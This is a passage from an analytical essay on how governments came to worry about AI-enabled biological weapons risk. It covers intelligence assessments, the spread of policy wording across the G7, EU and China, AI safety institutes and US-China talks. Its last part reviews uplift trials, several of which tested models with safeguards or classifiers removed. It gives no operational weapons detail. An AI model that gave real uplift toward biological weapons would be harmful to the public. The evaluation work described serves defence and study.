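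Later editions contain even less about AI and biological weapons. In March 2025 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2025) attributed biological threats to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. It discussed Chinese language models as a means of deception but did not connect AI with biological weapons. In March 2026 the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) wrote that advances in biotechnology "could lead to novel biological threats". It listed the same four advances as in 2024: bioinformatics, synthetic biology, nanotechnology and genome editing. In the intervening two years AI companies had announced special biological safeguards, but the agencies had not added AI to the list.

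In the 2026 assessment, the agencies considered lone offenders based in the United States the most likely source of a domestic terrorist attack, but neither of their two examples, attacks in New Orleans and in Boulder, Colorado, involved a biological weapon. The biological section concerned governments that "probably maintain" offensive programmes. The agencies hardly connected lone attackers with biological weapons, though AI companies usually discuss the two together.

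Coverage may be thin because the 2025 and 2026 editions concentrate on direct threats during the next year, which leaves less room for an unlikely event with terrible consequences. The agencies may also have written more in classified reports. Cuts to biological specialists since 2025 could explain the thin coverage in 2026, but not in 2024. Congress and the public learned about AI-enabled biological risk mainly from sources other than these assessments.

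The Department of Homeland Security addressed the risk directly because Biden's Executive Order 14110 required it to. Its office for countering weapons of mass destruction finished a 24-page report in April 2024, and the department published it on 21 June, according to the trade outlet MeriTalk. Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024) quotes the report's warning about attackers' "enhanced ability to conceptualize and conduct" chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks.

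Nextgov's *DHS report details AI’s potential to amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024) describes how the US Department of Homeland Security thought AI might increase these threats. Public AI tools could make information about weapons easier to find. An attacker without a laboratory might then use a "cloud lab", where customers order experiments remotely, perhaps anonymously. The department considered existing American rules too weak to catch every such case. It recommended keeping sensitive biological data out of public training material for language models, overseeing remote laboratories more closely, and issuing federal guidance on how developers release biological AI tools.

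In *How the Department of Homeland Security’s WMD office sees the AI threat*, Mary Ellen Callahan, who led the office, told Nover that she was "more sanguine now" that she had studied AI more closely, and that physically creating such weapons "remains hard". Her office concentrated on chemistry and biology because AI was further advanced in those fields, and because the Department of Energy was writing a separate classified report on nuclear and radiological threats. The focus therefore did not reflect a judgement that biology was the most dangerous of the four.

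Homeland Security's report gave the concern a more official form, but the White House had requested the report, and AI companies had already warned Congress before that. FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges* describes the recommendations as building on promises that AI companies had made to the White House.

The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress created in 2021, reported in April 2025. Its main fear was that China would overtake the United States in biotechnology, and it asked for at least $15 billion over five years to prevent that. CSIS quotes the commission's argument that the country must "detect and characterize the widest possible array of biological threats", a passage about adversaries' misuse of biotechnology in general. The commission treated AI largely as a way to speed up American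 biotechnology, and its language was closer to that of an arms race than to warnings about chatbots helping terrorists.

### British risk registers and the intelligence paper of 2023

British risk registers, the public lists of emergencies the government prepares for, included unconventional attacks from the first edition in 2008. The August 2023 edition still listed AI separately from biological attack. It described a large chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack as a threat with potentially catastrophic effects, and AI as a long-term risk, with misinformation and lost economic competitiveness as examples.

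Two months later, the government published papers on the dangers of advanced AI before the Bletchley summit. In a speech on 26 October, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said that they included an assessment by the British intelligence agencies, and warned that AI could "make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons". The paper on risks up to 2025 was more guarded. It said that AI was likely to help violent groups gather knowledge about such weapons, but that the need for components, equipment and tacit knowledge was likely to remain an obstacle. It also said that these barriers were falling and that AI could make them fall faster.

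This is better evidence for the threat-framing explanation than anything in the American annual assessments, because intelligence officials contributed to a public document while British policy was taking shape. But they contributed after Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had promised the government early access to their models, and after the Biological Security Strategy had mentioned AI. The agencies may have advised ministers privately before June 2023. Without records of that advice, it is impossible to say whether they raised the subject or answered questions about it.

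### Iraq and the dispute over skill

The agencies' record on biological weapons gives other governments some reason for caution. In October 2002 American agencies reported that Iraq had biological weapons and mobile plants for making more. Much of the evidence for the mobile plants came from one Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, whose account was false. After the invasion, inspectors found neither the plants nor the weapons. In 2005 the WMD Commission, which President George W. Bush had appointed, concluded that the agencies were "dead wrong in almost all" of their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons. It found that they had collected little good information, failed to check dubious sources, and not made clear how much of their analysis depended on assumptions.

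Britain made similar mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists (2010) called Brian Jones's book *Failing Intelligence* a remarkable account of how intelligence on Iraqi weapons "was shaped and packaged" in Britain. Jones had led the defence intelligence analysts who worked on such weapons, and had objected at the time to the certainty of the government's claims. The United States and Britain, the two countries most concerned about AI-enabled biological risk, both went to war over Iraqi biological weapons that did not exist.

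In *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?*, Kathleen Vogel (2013), then at Cornell University, argued that social factors in laboratories, government organisations and politics had shaped American assessments since the 1990s. She examined Soviet work on anthrax, Iraq's supposed mobile laboratories and two experiments in which scientists built viruses from synthetic DNA. According to Patel (2013), in a report on a talk by Vogel, analysts concentrate on written knowledge and on what a technology can produce, and pay less attention to the tacit knowledge needed to use it.

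A policy brief from the Belfer Center applied the same criticism to research on the bird flu virus H5N1. In 2011 two teams reported changes that let the virus spread through the air between ferrets, and American officials debated whether journals should publish the details. The brief faulted threat assessments for focusing on "technical minutiae" instead of the social and scientific conditions that would determine whether terrorists could use the work.

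Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris (2014), in *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, criticised the idea that biology was becoming "de-skilled", so that cheap DNA and published genomes would soon let almost anyone make a pathogen. They found that this idea overlooked laboratory practice and the role of institutions, and that it presented speculative futures as present or imminent. They thought it was popular partly because it made synthetic biology look powerful and promising as well as dangerous. Warnings about AI can similarly make a company's product look powerful.

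Iraq only partly supports the criticism that analysts underrate laboratory skill. The country had produced anthrax and botulinum toxin before the 1991 Gulf War and had concealed the programme until 1995, so analysts were right to think it had once had the necessary people. Their main mistake was to assume, without enough evidence, that the programme had continued, and then to trust a source who appeared to confirm this.

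Defenders of the agencies can point to the opposite mistake, because Western governments underestimated the Soviet programme until Pasechnik defected, and United Nations inspectors took four years to establish that Iraq had made biological weapons before 1991. An analyst who had waited for conclusive proof would have missed both. These cases are a good reason to take uncertain warnings about states seriously, but a weaker reason to fear small groups, because the Soviet Union needed tens of thousands of people for its programme. When it expanded anthrax production to Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, it sent experienced staff instead of relying on written instructions.

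Language models complicate the critics' argument. Jefferson and colleagues were writing about cheaper DNA and online genomes, which cannot show a beginner why an experiment has failed, whereas a language model can at least offer a possible explanation. AI companies now test models on laboratory troubleshooting, so they have partly accepted that skill is the obstacle and are asking whether AI reduces it. The critics also saw risks in biology. Filippa Lentzos, one of the three, later gave The Biologist an interview headlined *The experiments we're doing today are riskier than they've ever been*, which referred to research that skilled scientists were already doing.

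### Japan, Canada and Australia

Japan is not among the countries most concerned about AI-enabled biological risk, which suggests that experience of an attack is not enough to create lasting concern. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to use botulinum toxin several times in the early 1990s. In 1993 it sprayed anthrax from a Tokyo rooftop. Neighbours complained about the smell, but nobody is known to have fallen ill. The cult had grown a harmless strain used in animal vaccines. Its later sarin attacks killed and injured more people than any American terrorist group has with a chemical or biological weapon.

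Japanese authorities responded mainly to the cult and its nerve agent. Parliament banned the production and possession of sarin within weeks of the subway attack, a court ordered the cult's dissolution as a religious corporation, and a 1999 law allowed the authorities to monitor it. Parliament tightened controls on dangerous pathogens only in 2006. In the United States, Nunn and others treated the same attacks as a warning about weapons of mass destruction in the hands of any small group. Officials' interpretations of the attacks mattered more than the attacks themselves. Japan chaired the G7 in 2023 when the group agreed its warning about AI and biological weapons, but the Japanese government has built no programme on the subject comparable to the American or British ones.

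Canada and Australia provide a more direct test, because they belong to the Five Eyes alliance and have cooperated with Britain and the United States on biological defence for decades. Scientists in both countries have also done alarming experiments. In 2001 a team in Canberra reported accidentally making a mousepox virus that killed even vaccinated mice, and the horsepox synthesis that worried American officials took place in Alberta. Australia chairs the Australia Group, through which governments coordinate export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons.

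Shared intelligence probably did not produce the concern, because Canada and Australia would then have been expected to act early and in similar terms. Both signed the Bletchley Declaration, but Canada did not launch its AI safety institute until November 2024, and Australia announced one a year later. Neither government appears to have published an assessment of AI and biological weapons comparable to the Homeland Security report or the British paper of 2023. Australia's domestic intelligence chief, Mike Burgess, has warned about AI chiefly because it could speed up radicalisation and spread propaganda. In Canada, the recent biosecurity case that drew the most political attention involved two scientists whom the government dismissed from its high-security laboratory in Winnipeg over their ties to Chinese institutions.

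Secrecy might explain part of this gap, and smaller governments may leave expensive testing to their allies. A bias towards English-language sources cannot explain it, since both governments publish in English. Access to the same intelligence did not produce the same level of visible concern, so the prediction largely fails.

The history of biodefence helps explain American concern. The anthrax letters led to years of spending on offices, laboratories and careers in the field, and the people in them were ready to ask what AI might change. Britain, Canada and Australia had no comparable shock and built no biodefence establishment of that size. Britain had debriefed Pasechnik and kept its defence laboratory at Porton Down, but Canada also kept a defence laboratory and shared the wartime history, so history does little to explain why Britain moved so much faster than Canada in 2023. The more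 obvious difference that year was that British ministers had secured early access to the leading companies' models and set up a taskforce to test them.

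## How the concern spread from one government to another

After Britain set up a taskforce to test AI models, several other governments copied it by setting up their own institutes. European and Chinese officials also borrowed phrases about biological weapons from American and G7 documents of 2023. Far fewer governments tested models for biological misuse, and by 2025 the warning about biological weapons no longer came up at the summits that had helped spread it.

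### Four mechanisms

In a 2008 study of anti-smoking rules in 675 American cities, the political scientists Charles Shipan and Craig Volden distinguished four ways a policy can spread from one government to another. Each would leave different evidence if it had spread concern about AI-enabled biological risk.

| Mechanism | What happens | Trace it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | A government adopts a policy because it worked elsewhere | Officials cite another country's test results and change course when the results change |
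| Competition | A government adopts or avoids a policy because of what rivals gain or lose | Positions follow the interests of domestic companies |
| Imitation | A government copies one it admires without checking the results | Borrowed wording, and new bodies with little money or staff |
| Coercion | A stronger government or market imposes conditions | Compliance that lapses when the condition goes |

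Shipan and Volden found that imitation had a short-lived effect and that larger cities were less prone to it. If the same holds for countries, a government that took up the issue of biological risk because Britain had should lose interest fairly soon unless something else sustains its interest.

### A missing comma

On 21 July 2023 seven American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made voluntary promises to the White House. They agreed to examine biological, chemical and radiological risks, such as the ways AI could "lower barriers to entry for weapons development, design, acquisition, or use". In October the G7 countries put almost the same clause into their code of conduct, adding nuclear risks and a reference to non-state actors.

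The EU's AI Act of 2024 repeats the clause, again without the comma. Its preamble attributes the list of dangers to "international approaches", and the same paragraph takes a phrase about "unintended issues of control" from the Bletchley Declaration. Governments working independently would not omit the same comma, which rules out what Braun and Gilardi call spurious diffusion.

China's AI Safety Governance Framework of September 2024 appears to draw on a different American text, Executive Order 14110. The executive order described AI that might help non-experts "design, synthesize, acquire, or use" weapons of mass destruction as a danger to national security, the economy and public health, and gave the automated discovery of software flaws as a second example. The framework lists the same three areas at risk, the same four verbs and the same second example, in the same sequence.

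The match is good evidence that the Chinese drafters had read the executive order, but it doesn't show that they were worried. They may have wanted a respectable list of dangers and used an existing one. The second version of the framework, a year later, is better evidence that its drafters had thought about the danger, because they explained it in their own terms. They wrote that training data includes theoretical knowledge about such weapons and that extremists might use a model to retrieve it.

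### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The Bletchley summit of November 2023 brought the subject to many more governments at once. UKTN (2023) reported that 28 countries, including the United States and China, had signed the summit's declaration. The British hosts had prepared a text broad enough for all of them to accept. The signatories said they were especially concerned about "biotechnology", but the text did not mention biological weapons.

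| Text | Who drafted it | Who accepted it | On biological misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Britain | 28 countries and the EU | Special concern about biotechnology |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | South Korea and Britain | 27 countries and the EU, without China | AI could help non-state actors make or use biological weapons |
| Seoul company commitments, May 2024 | South Korea and Britain, with the companies | 16 companies at first, including China's Zhipu AI | None; each company sets its own thresholds for severe risks |
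| Paris statement, February 2025 | France, with India as co-chair | About 60 countries, including China but not the United States or Britain | None |
| EU code of practice, July 2025 | Independent experts whom the European Commission appointed | Most leading American developers and Mistral, but not Meta | One of four groups of risks that signatories must assess |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | India | More than 80 countries and organisations, including the United States, Britain and China | None |

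The wording became sharper at Seoul, where ministers said that severe risks could arise if AI gave meaningful help to non-state actors seeking chemical or biological weapons, and cited the Biological Weapons Convention. China attended but did not sign, although it had accepted the milder wording six months earlier. The reference to weapons might have deterred it, but Chinese officials could equally have objected to Britain and its allies leading the process.

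At the Paris summit, by contrast, President Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI. The summit's statement concentrated on access, jobs and energy use, and omitted AI-enabled biological risk. The United States and Britain, the two countries that had done most about that risk, both refused to sign. The American vice president, JD Vance, told delegates that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. The British government complained that the statement did not deal adequately with national security.

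This is consistent with the biological warning having to compete with the hosts' other priorities. France had a domestic developer to protect and investors to attract, and the host of a summit largely decides what the final statement covers. India's priorities in 2026 were development and wider access to AI, and the voluntary commitments that companies made in New Delhi concerned data on how people use AI and testing in more languages. No government at either meeting appears to have argued that the biological warning was wrong.

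### Institutes that do different work

The idea of an AI safety institute spread quickly. The United States announced one during the Bletchley summit, and Japan and Singapore followed within about six months. Canada opened its institute 12 months after Britain's, France followed after 14 months and Australia after 24. In November 2024, nine countries and the EU launched an international network of these institutes in San Francisco. Kenya joined before it had its own institute.

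Some of this spread was real learning between governments. The British institute released Inspect, its software for testing models, for free in May 2024. In Braun and Gilardi's model, that lowers *C*, the cost of switching, for any government that wants to run tests. The British and American institutes also tested models together before release, including OpenAI's o1 and a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and examined the biological capabilities of both.

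The wider network concentrated on other subjects. Its first three joint exercises covered general knowledge, performance in different languages, leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks. A government could thus have a safety institute and belong to the network without ever testing a model for biological misuse. One reason may be that biological tests can draw on classified knowledge that Britain and the United States share more readily with each other than with the network's eight other members. Another may be funding, since Canada gave its institute 50 million Canadian dollars over five years, while Britain initially announced £100 million for its taskforce.

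The network has since dropped "safety" from its name, as the British and American institutes had already done. A body modelled on Britain's institute can end up working on whatever its own ministers care about, and most of those ministers were not asking about pathogens.

### The scientists' report and the EU code

Governments at Bletchley also commissioned what became the *International AI Safety Report*. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, the British institute provides its secretariat, and about 30 countries, including China, nominated members of its advisory panel. Independent experts write the text, so a government can nominate a panel member without accepting the report's conclusions.

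The successive editions are the best evidence of learning, because their assessment of biological risk changed as researchers published more tests. The interim version of May 2024 found that general-purpose AI posed no clear present threat in biology, but that future threats were hard to rule out. The 2026 edition described companies that had added safeguards because they could no longer rule out that their models would give novices serious help. An official in a country without biosecurity specialists could follow that change without relying on a company or on the American government, which declined to back the 2026 edition.

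Some of the same people then helped to write the EU's code of practice. Bengio chaired the group working on technical measures to reduce risk. One of its vice-chairs, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had advised the British government and helped to set up its institute. Under the code, developers are asked to consider whether a model lowers the barriers to a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack, and whether it would make such an attack more damaging. Sandbrink distinguished these two dangers in 2023.

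The EU inherited this content and added legal pressure. The code is voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is binding, and a developer in California or Hangzhou must assess the risk if it places one of the most capable general-purpose models on the European market. This is close to coercion, but it applies to companies and does not make foreign governments share the concern.

### Signing without acting

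The Bletchley declaration created no duties, and its signatories did not have to report on what they did next. The UK government named Brazil, India, Kenya, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia among the countries that endorsed it. A second paper from the same summit, on testing models for safety, committed its signatories to more. Bird & Bird's *Global superpowers sign agreement on AI safety at Bletchley Park* reports that only 10 countries signed it, along with leading technology companies. Neither China nor any of those five countries was among them.

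Brazil, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia do not appear to have adopted any domestic policy on AI-enabled biological risk since then. Brazil's government was still interested in AI, and in 2024 it proposed to spend about 23 billion reais on the technology over four years, largely on infrastructure and business. Only the British and American institutes are known to have tested leading companies' models for biological misuse before release, so the number of countries falls from 28 to 10 to two as the commitment becomes more demanding.

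This pattern fits imitation better than learning. A minister who signs a declaration alongside the American vice president gains some prestige, whatever the text says about biotechnology. But signing may also have had slower effects that are hard to observe. A junior official in Brasília or Abuja who had to brief the minister on the declaration would have read about the risk, possibly for the first time.

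### Unofficial talks with Chinese experts

Specialists have discussed AI-enabled biological risk with Chinese colleagues for longer and in more detail than governments have. INHR, an American-registered non-profit with an office in Geneva, and the think tank CNAS run a dialogue that mainly concerns military AI. The dialogue's members come from 13 countries, including China, Russia and India. In May 2024 it set up a working group on AI and biology, which met in Thailand and the United States and later at events in Geneva and Shanghai.

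The result was INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025), which reached a United Nations disarmament meeting that December. Its 20 proposals include testing both general-purpose and biological models for dangerous capabilities, requiring synthesis screening, and having each government name one agency as its official contact on the subject for other governments. The working group also suggested that governments consider limits on open release, including release of the weights of some models trained on sensitive biological data. That is a notable proposal for Chinese bodies to endorse, because many Chinese companies release open-weight models.

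Fourteen organisations endorsed the text. Four were Chinese, including Tianjin University's biosafety centre, the AI safety company Concordia AI, and a laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The British and American endorsers included the Johns Hopkins center, the Council on Strategic Risks and Sentinel Bio, all prominent in the small circle that shaped the debate in Washington. INHR thanks Founders Pledge, a charity for entrepreneurs with roots in effective altruism, for funding the dialogue. CNAS experts helped draft the text, although CNAS does not endorse such documents.

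The wording has the same origins. After listing the same three kinds of security as Executive Order 14110, the preamble warns of AI "significantly lowering barriers to design, synthesize, acquire, and use biological weapons", repeating the order's four verbs. The glossary adapts its definition of a general-purpose model from the EU's AI Act. The working group also borrowed from China, citing the Tianjin guidelines for scientists' codes of conduct as a precedent.

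It is uncertain how far such a text represents China's position. Members of the working group took part as individuals, and an endorsement from a university centre does not commit a ministry. The list of supporters also changed in a later, undated INHR version, which no longer includes St Petersburg State University, the only Russian endorser, and adds groups from Hong Kong and from Belgium and Switzerland.

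The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior scientists, among them Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, six months before the Chinese framework appeared, they proposed several red lines for AI. One was that no system should substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction or violate the Biological Weapons Convention. Scientists of Yao's standing have access to Chinese officials, so these meetings could have influenced the framework, but its wording is more direct evidence of influence from the executive order. The group was still meeting two years later and issued a further statement from London in April 2026.

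### Trump and Xi

Official talks between the two governments have produced much less on biology. Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to begin formal talks on AI, which the Carnegie Endowment (2023) called "a modest deliverable". Officials met once, in Geneva in May 2024. According to Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, unofficial talks between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University had helped prepare that meeting, and the governments did not follow up on it.

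Trump and Xi revived the idea in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Analysts had suggested beforehand that both leaders feared AI-designed biological weapons, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing*. Before the leaders' next summit, in Washington that September, the United States proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could affect national security. *Bessent* (Sedensky, 2026) reported the proposal and noted that Chinese state media mentioned only issues "relating to AI".

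At the September summit, China and the United States agreed to hold the dialogue, with an exchange due in November, and to create a channel for AI incidents. China's Foreign Ministry's *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) covers AI in one of its eight points and does not mention biology. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, called the Chinese statement "light on details". The channel could be used to warn about a pathogen, but by mid-November the two governments had not said publicly what would count as an incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expected to discuss pre-release checks on advanced models, which might include biological tests.

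After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent emphasised their agreement that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also quotes him on the need for American labs to keep their lead over "dangerous" Chinese models. Chinese officials have some reason to see American warnings about AI as part of that competition.

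The rivalry could even make the danger worse. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump-Xi Summit*, a September 2026 commentary, the biosecurity specialist Nathan Paxton argued that China might see exclusion from powerful AI as a threat and reconsider whether the United States wanted biological weapons. A warning meant to encourage caution could therefore make China more suspicious. Paxton is speculating, and he offers no evidence that Chinese leaders have reacted this way. But such suspicion would not be new, since Chinese officials have previously made accusations against American military laboratories.

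Unofficial participants are more hopeful. In *From Geneva*, Hass and Edelman (2026) drew on seven years of talks with Chinese experts and discussed AI-enabled biological risk as a concern the two sides share. They may well be right about the experts, but experts are the people most likely to attend such talks, and their views may not be typical in China.

### Did Beijing and Brussels get there on their own?

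China recognized on its own that biology could be dangerous. In 2015 it proposed a code of conduct for biologists to members of the Biological Weapons Convention. It passed a Biosecurity Law during the Covid-19 pandemic, and the law took effect in April 2021. In October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit, the Chinese government published a Global AI Governance Initiative that called for action against terrorists' misuse of AI.

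That initiative is the most useful document for dating the concern, because it shows that Chinese officials were already worried about terrorists using AI but does not mention biological weapons. Those appeared in the September 2024 framework, in wording that matched the executive order's. Most likely, Chinese officials had a long-standing policy on biosecurity and a newer one on AI, and got the idea of how to connect them from American documents. Johns Hopkins specialists also helped write the Tianjin guidelines, which makes it harder to argue that the concern took a purely Chinese route.

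The EU has a stronger claim to originality in its method. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT, and planned from the start to regulate AI by degree of risk. The proposal had no rules for general-purpose models and did not mention biological weapons. Legislators added both later, and the missing comma shows which earlier text they took some of the wording from. The EU passed a binding law, which neither Washington nor London had been willing to do, but it took the example of biological weapons from abroad.

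### Where the trail starts

The European clause derives, by way of the G7, from the promises that seven companies made to the White House in July 2023, and the Chinese clause derives from a presidential order issued three months later. The spread from one government to another doesn't explain why Americans put biology into either document. Company tests, funded specialists and former intelligence researchers had all reached the White House by then, so the other explanations are still needed.

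Britain's Biological Security Strategy mentioned AI in June 2023, a month before the White House promises, so Britain does not fit well into an account in which the concern spread from the United States. British officials may have heard the concern early from the same companies and specialists as their American colleagues. Spread between governments explains the delay in other countries much better than it explains why Britain and the United States started at about the same time.

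Official mentions of the risk and institutes to study AI safety spread fairly quickly. The EU and China both mentioned the risk in official texts within a year of the executive order, and other governments set up institutes between a few months and two years after Britain did. Testing for biological misuse has spread more slowly, though the EU has begun to pay for it. In 2025 its AI Office sought contractors for a €9 million programme that included chemical and biological risks, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that break the rules for general-purpose models. In December 2025 the Commission also proposed a law to make synthesis screening compulsory. The US Congress had not passed such a law by June 2026.

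In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a safety framework that covers biological misuse, and the laboratory tested Chinese and foreign models against it. The laboratory is state-backed and Concordia AI is a small company, so their work may not reflect what the leading Chinese developers do. But they did more than copy a sentence, which suggests that the gap with China is closing faster among researchers than between governments.

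Other countries' lag behind the United States has shrunk partly because the United States slowed down. The American government lost most of its White House biosecurity staff in 2025.

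## Trials and incident reports on what language models add

When American and British officials wrote AI-enabled biological risk into policy in 2023, nobody had published a controlled experiment on it. The first such experiments, in early 2024, found no statistically significant uplift. Since 2025, written planning tests have found large gains, but the one large laboratory trial found no significant difference in how many novices finished its core tasks. Sceptics could cite the published experiments in 2024, but they now have to accept the planning results and base their case on the laboratory trial.

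### Planning on paper

The best-known early evidence came from a 2023 class at MIT, where the biologist Kevin Esvelt asked students without scientific training to find out whether chatbots could help someone start a pandemic. Within an hour the chatbots had suggested several viruses and outlined how a person might obtain them. The exercise had no control group, and nobody tested whether the students could have acted on the answers.

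RAND (2024) added a comparison group. It put 36 people into 12 teams and gave each person up to 80 hours over seven weeks to plan a biological attack on paper. Four teams had only the internet, and the other eight also had one of two language models. Specialists graded the plans for viability. Teams with one model scored slightly below the internet-only teams and teams with the other scored slightly above, but neither difference was statistically significant. With only 12 plans, the study could have missed a fairly large effect. The models also refused some requests, so the result partly reflects their safeguards. RAND acknowledged that it had not measured how far the models fell short of what a planner would need.

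OpenAI published a larger study in the same month, with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Half of each group could use GPT-4 as well as the internet, and the biologists had a version that did not refuse dangerous questions. GPT-4 raised accuracy by 0.88 points on a 10-point scale for the biologists and by 0.25 for the students. Neither gain was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of outcomes it tested. The psychologist Gary Marcus argued that this correction had hidden a real effect. Such corrections reduce false alarms but make it easier to miss real effects, which may be the worse mistake in a safety test.

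RAND later published a paper that reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Brent and McKelvey questioned three models from 2024 about reconstructing a virus and judged their guidance accurate. They did not compare people with and without access to a model, so their paper is evidence of what information the models could provide, which is only part of uplift.

The first large gain in a company's controlled test came in 2025. Anthropic gave participants up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and biodefence experts graded the drafts. According to the system card for Claude Opus 4 (the technical document released with the model), participants with only the internet averaged 25% and those with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%, a 2.53-fold improvement. Each group had only eight to ten people. Anthropic had estimated that the risk would stay acceptable up to a 2.8-fold gain, but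 it considered 2.53 too close to that limit and added safeguards.

Anthropic presented its result as an update to RAND's, because models had improved greatly since 2023. That improvement probably explains part of the difference, but the two studies also differed in design. RAND's teams had weeks to work and used models that refused some requests, while Anthropic's participants had two days and a model with its safeguards removed. A short deadline favours whoever has the faster source of information, so it may account for some of the gain.

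Later tests support Anthropic's findings. According to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, novices with a language model were almost five times as likely as those with only the internet to write a feasible laboratory plan for recreating a virus. The institute does not sell models, so it has less reason than a company to exaggerate what they can do.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested novices on eight sets of computer-based biology problems. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets with expert scores, they also beat experts who had only the internet. But the models alone often did better than the novices who used them, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could give.

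Trained biologists also do better with a language model's help. In Anthropic's late 2025 tests of Claude Opus 4.5, people with doctorates scored 1.97 times as high on a written virology task with the model as without it. In a 2026 test of Claude Mythos Preview, biologists earned about 64% of the available marks with a model and 37% with the internet alone. The graders considered none of the biologists' plans fully workable.

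### 153 novices in a laboratory

Before 2026 the published laboratory studies were tiny. Anthropic's 2024 pilot had eight participants, and those without Claude did so well on its basic tasks that there was little room for improvement. A pilot at Los Alamos, an American government laboratory, tested ten employees with no laboratory experience and also found no significant difference.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger trial, which the research group Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' practice in the main techniques. They attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Staff taught them safety but no laboratory methods, and participants had to pick the right materials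 from a list that included irrelevant ones.

Seventy-six people were randomly assigned to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous answers. Everyone received four hours of training in using language models. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

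The participants practised pipetting, grew cells, assembled pieces of DNA, produced a harmless virus and measured RNA. These tasks stand in for rebuilding a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome, which the team had registered in advance, was how many people would complete the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| Outcome | With language models | Internet only | Statistical result |
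|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | Ratio 0.79, 95% interval 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% | P = 0.059 |
| Grew cells successfully, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | P = 0.025 |

The cell-growing task is the best sign that the models helped. People with models also finished it about six days sooner. But the task was one of several secondary outcomes, and the difference was statistically significant only among the 128 people who met the attendance rule, so it is more likely to be due to chance than a main result would be.

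After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the evidence from all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that a language model makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They also broke four of the tasks into 22 steps and found that the completion rate was higher in the group with language models for 21 of them. These 21 results are weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones.

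### What the null result rules out

If we treat the internet-only success rate of 6.6% as exact, the main result's interval for the ratio allows a true success rate with language models of about 1.6% to 17%. Language models are therefore unlikely to triple the success rate, but they could quite possibly double it.

The trial is more informative about the difference in percentage points than about the ratio. The published counts give a 95% range for the difference, from roughly ten points lower in the group with models to seven points higher. Before the trial, specialists and experienced forecasters had expected 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the group with models to finish. The data rule out a gap as large as the predicted 15 points, but not the predicted ratio of 2.25. The forecasters' main error was overestimating how many people would finish.

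Because so few participants finished, the trial had low statistical power, meaning a low chance of detecting a real effect. The team had planned for completion rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. At the internet-only group's actual rate, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and very little chance of detecting a smaller gain. If the 1.25-fold gain in growing cells had carried through to the end, it would have added about one finisher.

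People close to the trial have stressed different parts of the result. A commentary by one of the trial's senior researchers (METR, 2026) reported that several people had lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* emphasised "a positive trend". Both descriptions are fair, since the models probably did help a little, but less than the experts had expected. The trial does not show that language models make no difference in the laboratory.

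### Why the two kinds of test disagree

In a planning test, graders mark a written document, and a language model can write most of it, so a novice can get good marks by copying a good answer. In a laboratory the novice still has to carry the answer out, and one mistake can ruin a week's work. A grader can give a flawed plan 63%, but in the trial the assembled DNA had to match its target almost perfectly.

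The models also made mistakes that novices could not recognise. Participants with models first requested materials sooner than the internet-only group, but they asked for the correct materials at about the same rate. An expert might have noticed the errors and asked a better question. This may be why high scores on tests designed by experts are weak evidence of how much a model helps novices. OpenAI's o3, which had outperformed 94% of expert virologists at laboratory troubleshooting, was among the models available to participants.

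Some skills are easier to learn by watching, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. Over the eight weeks, participants with access to language models came to think them less useful, while those without access grew more convinced that the models would have helped.

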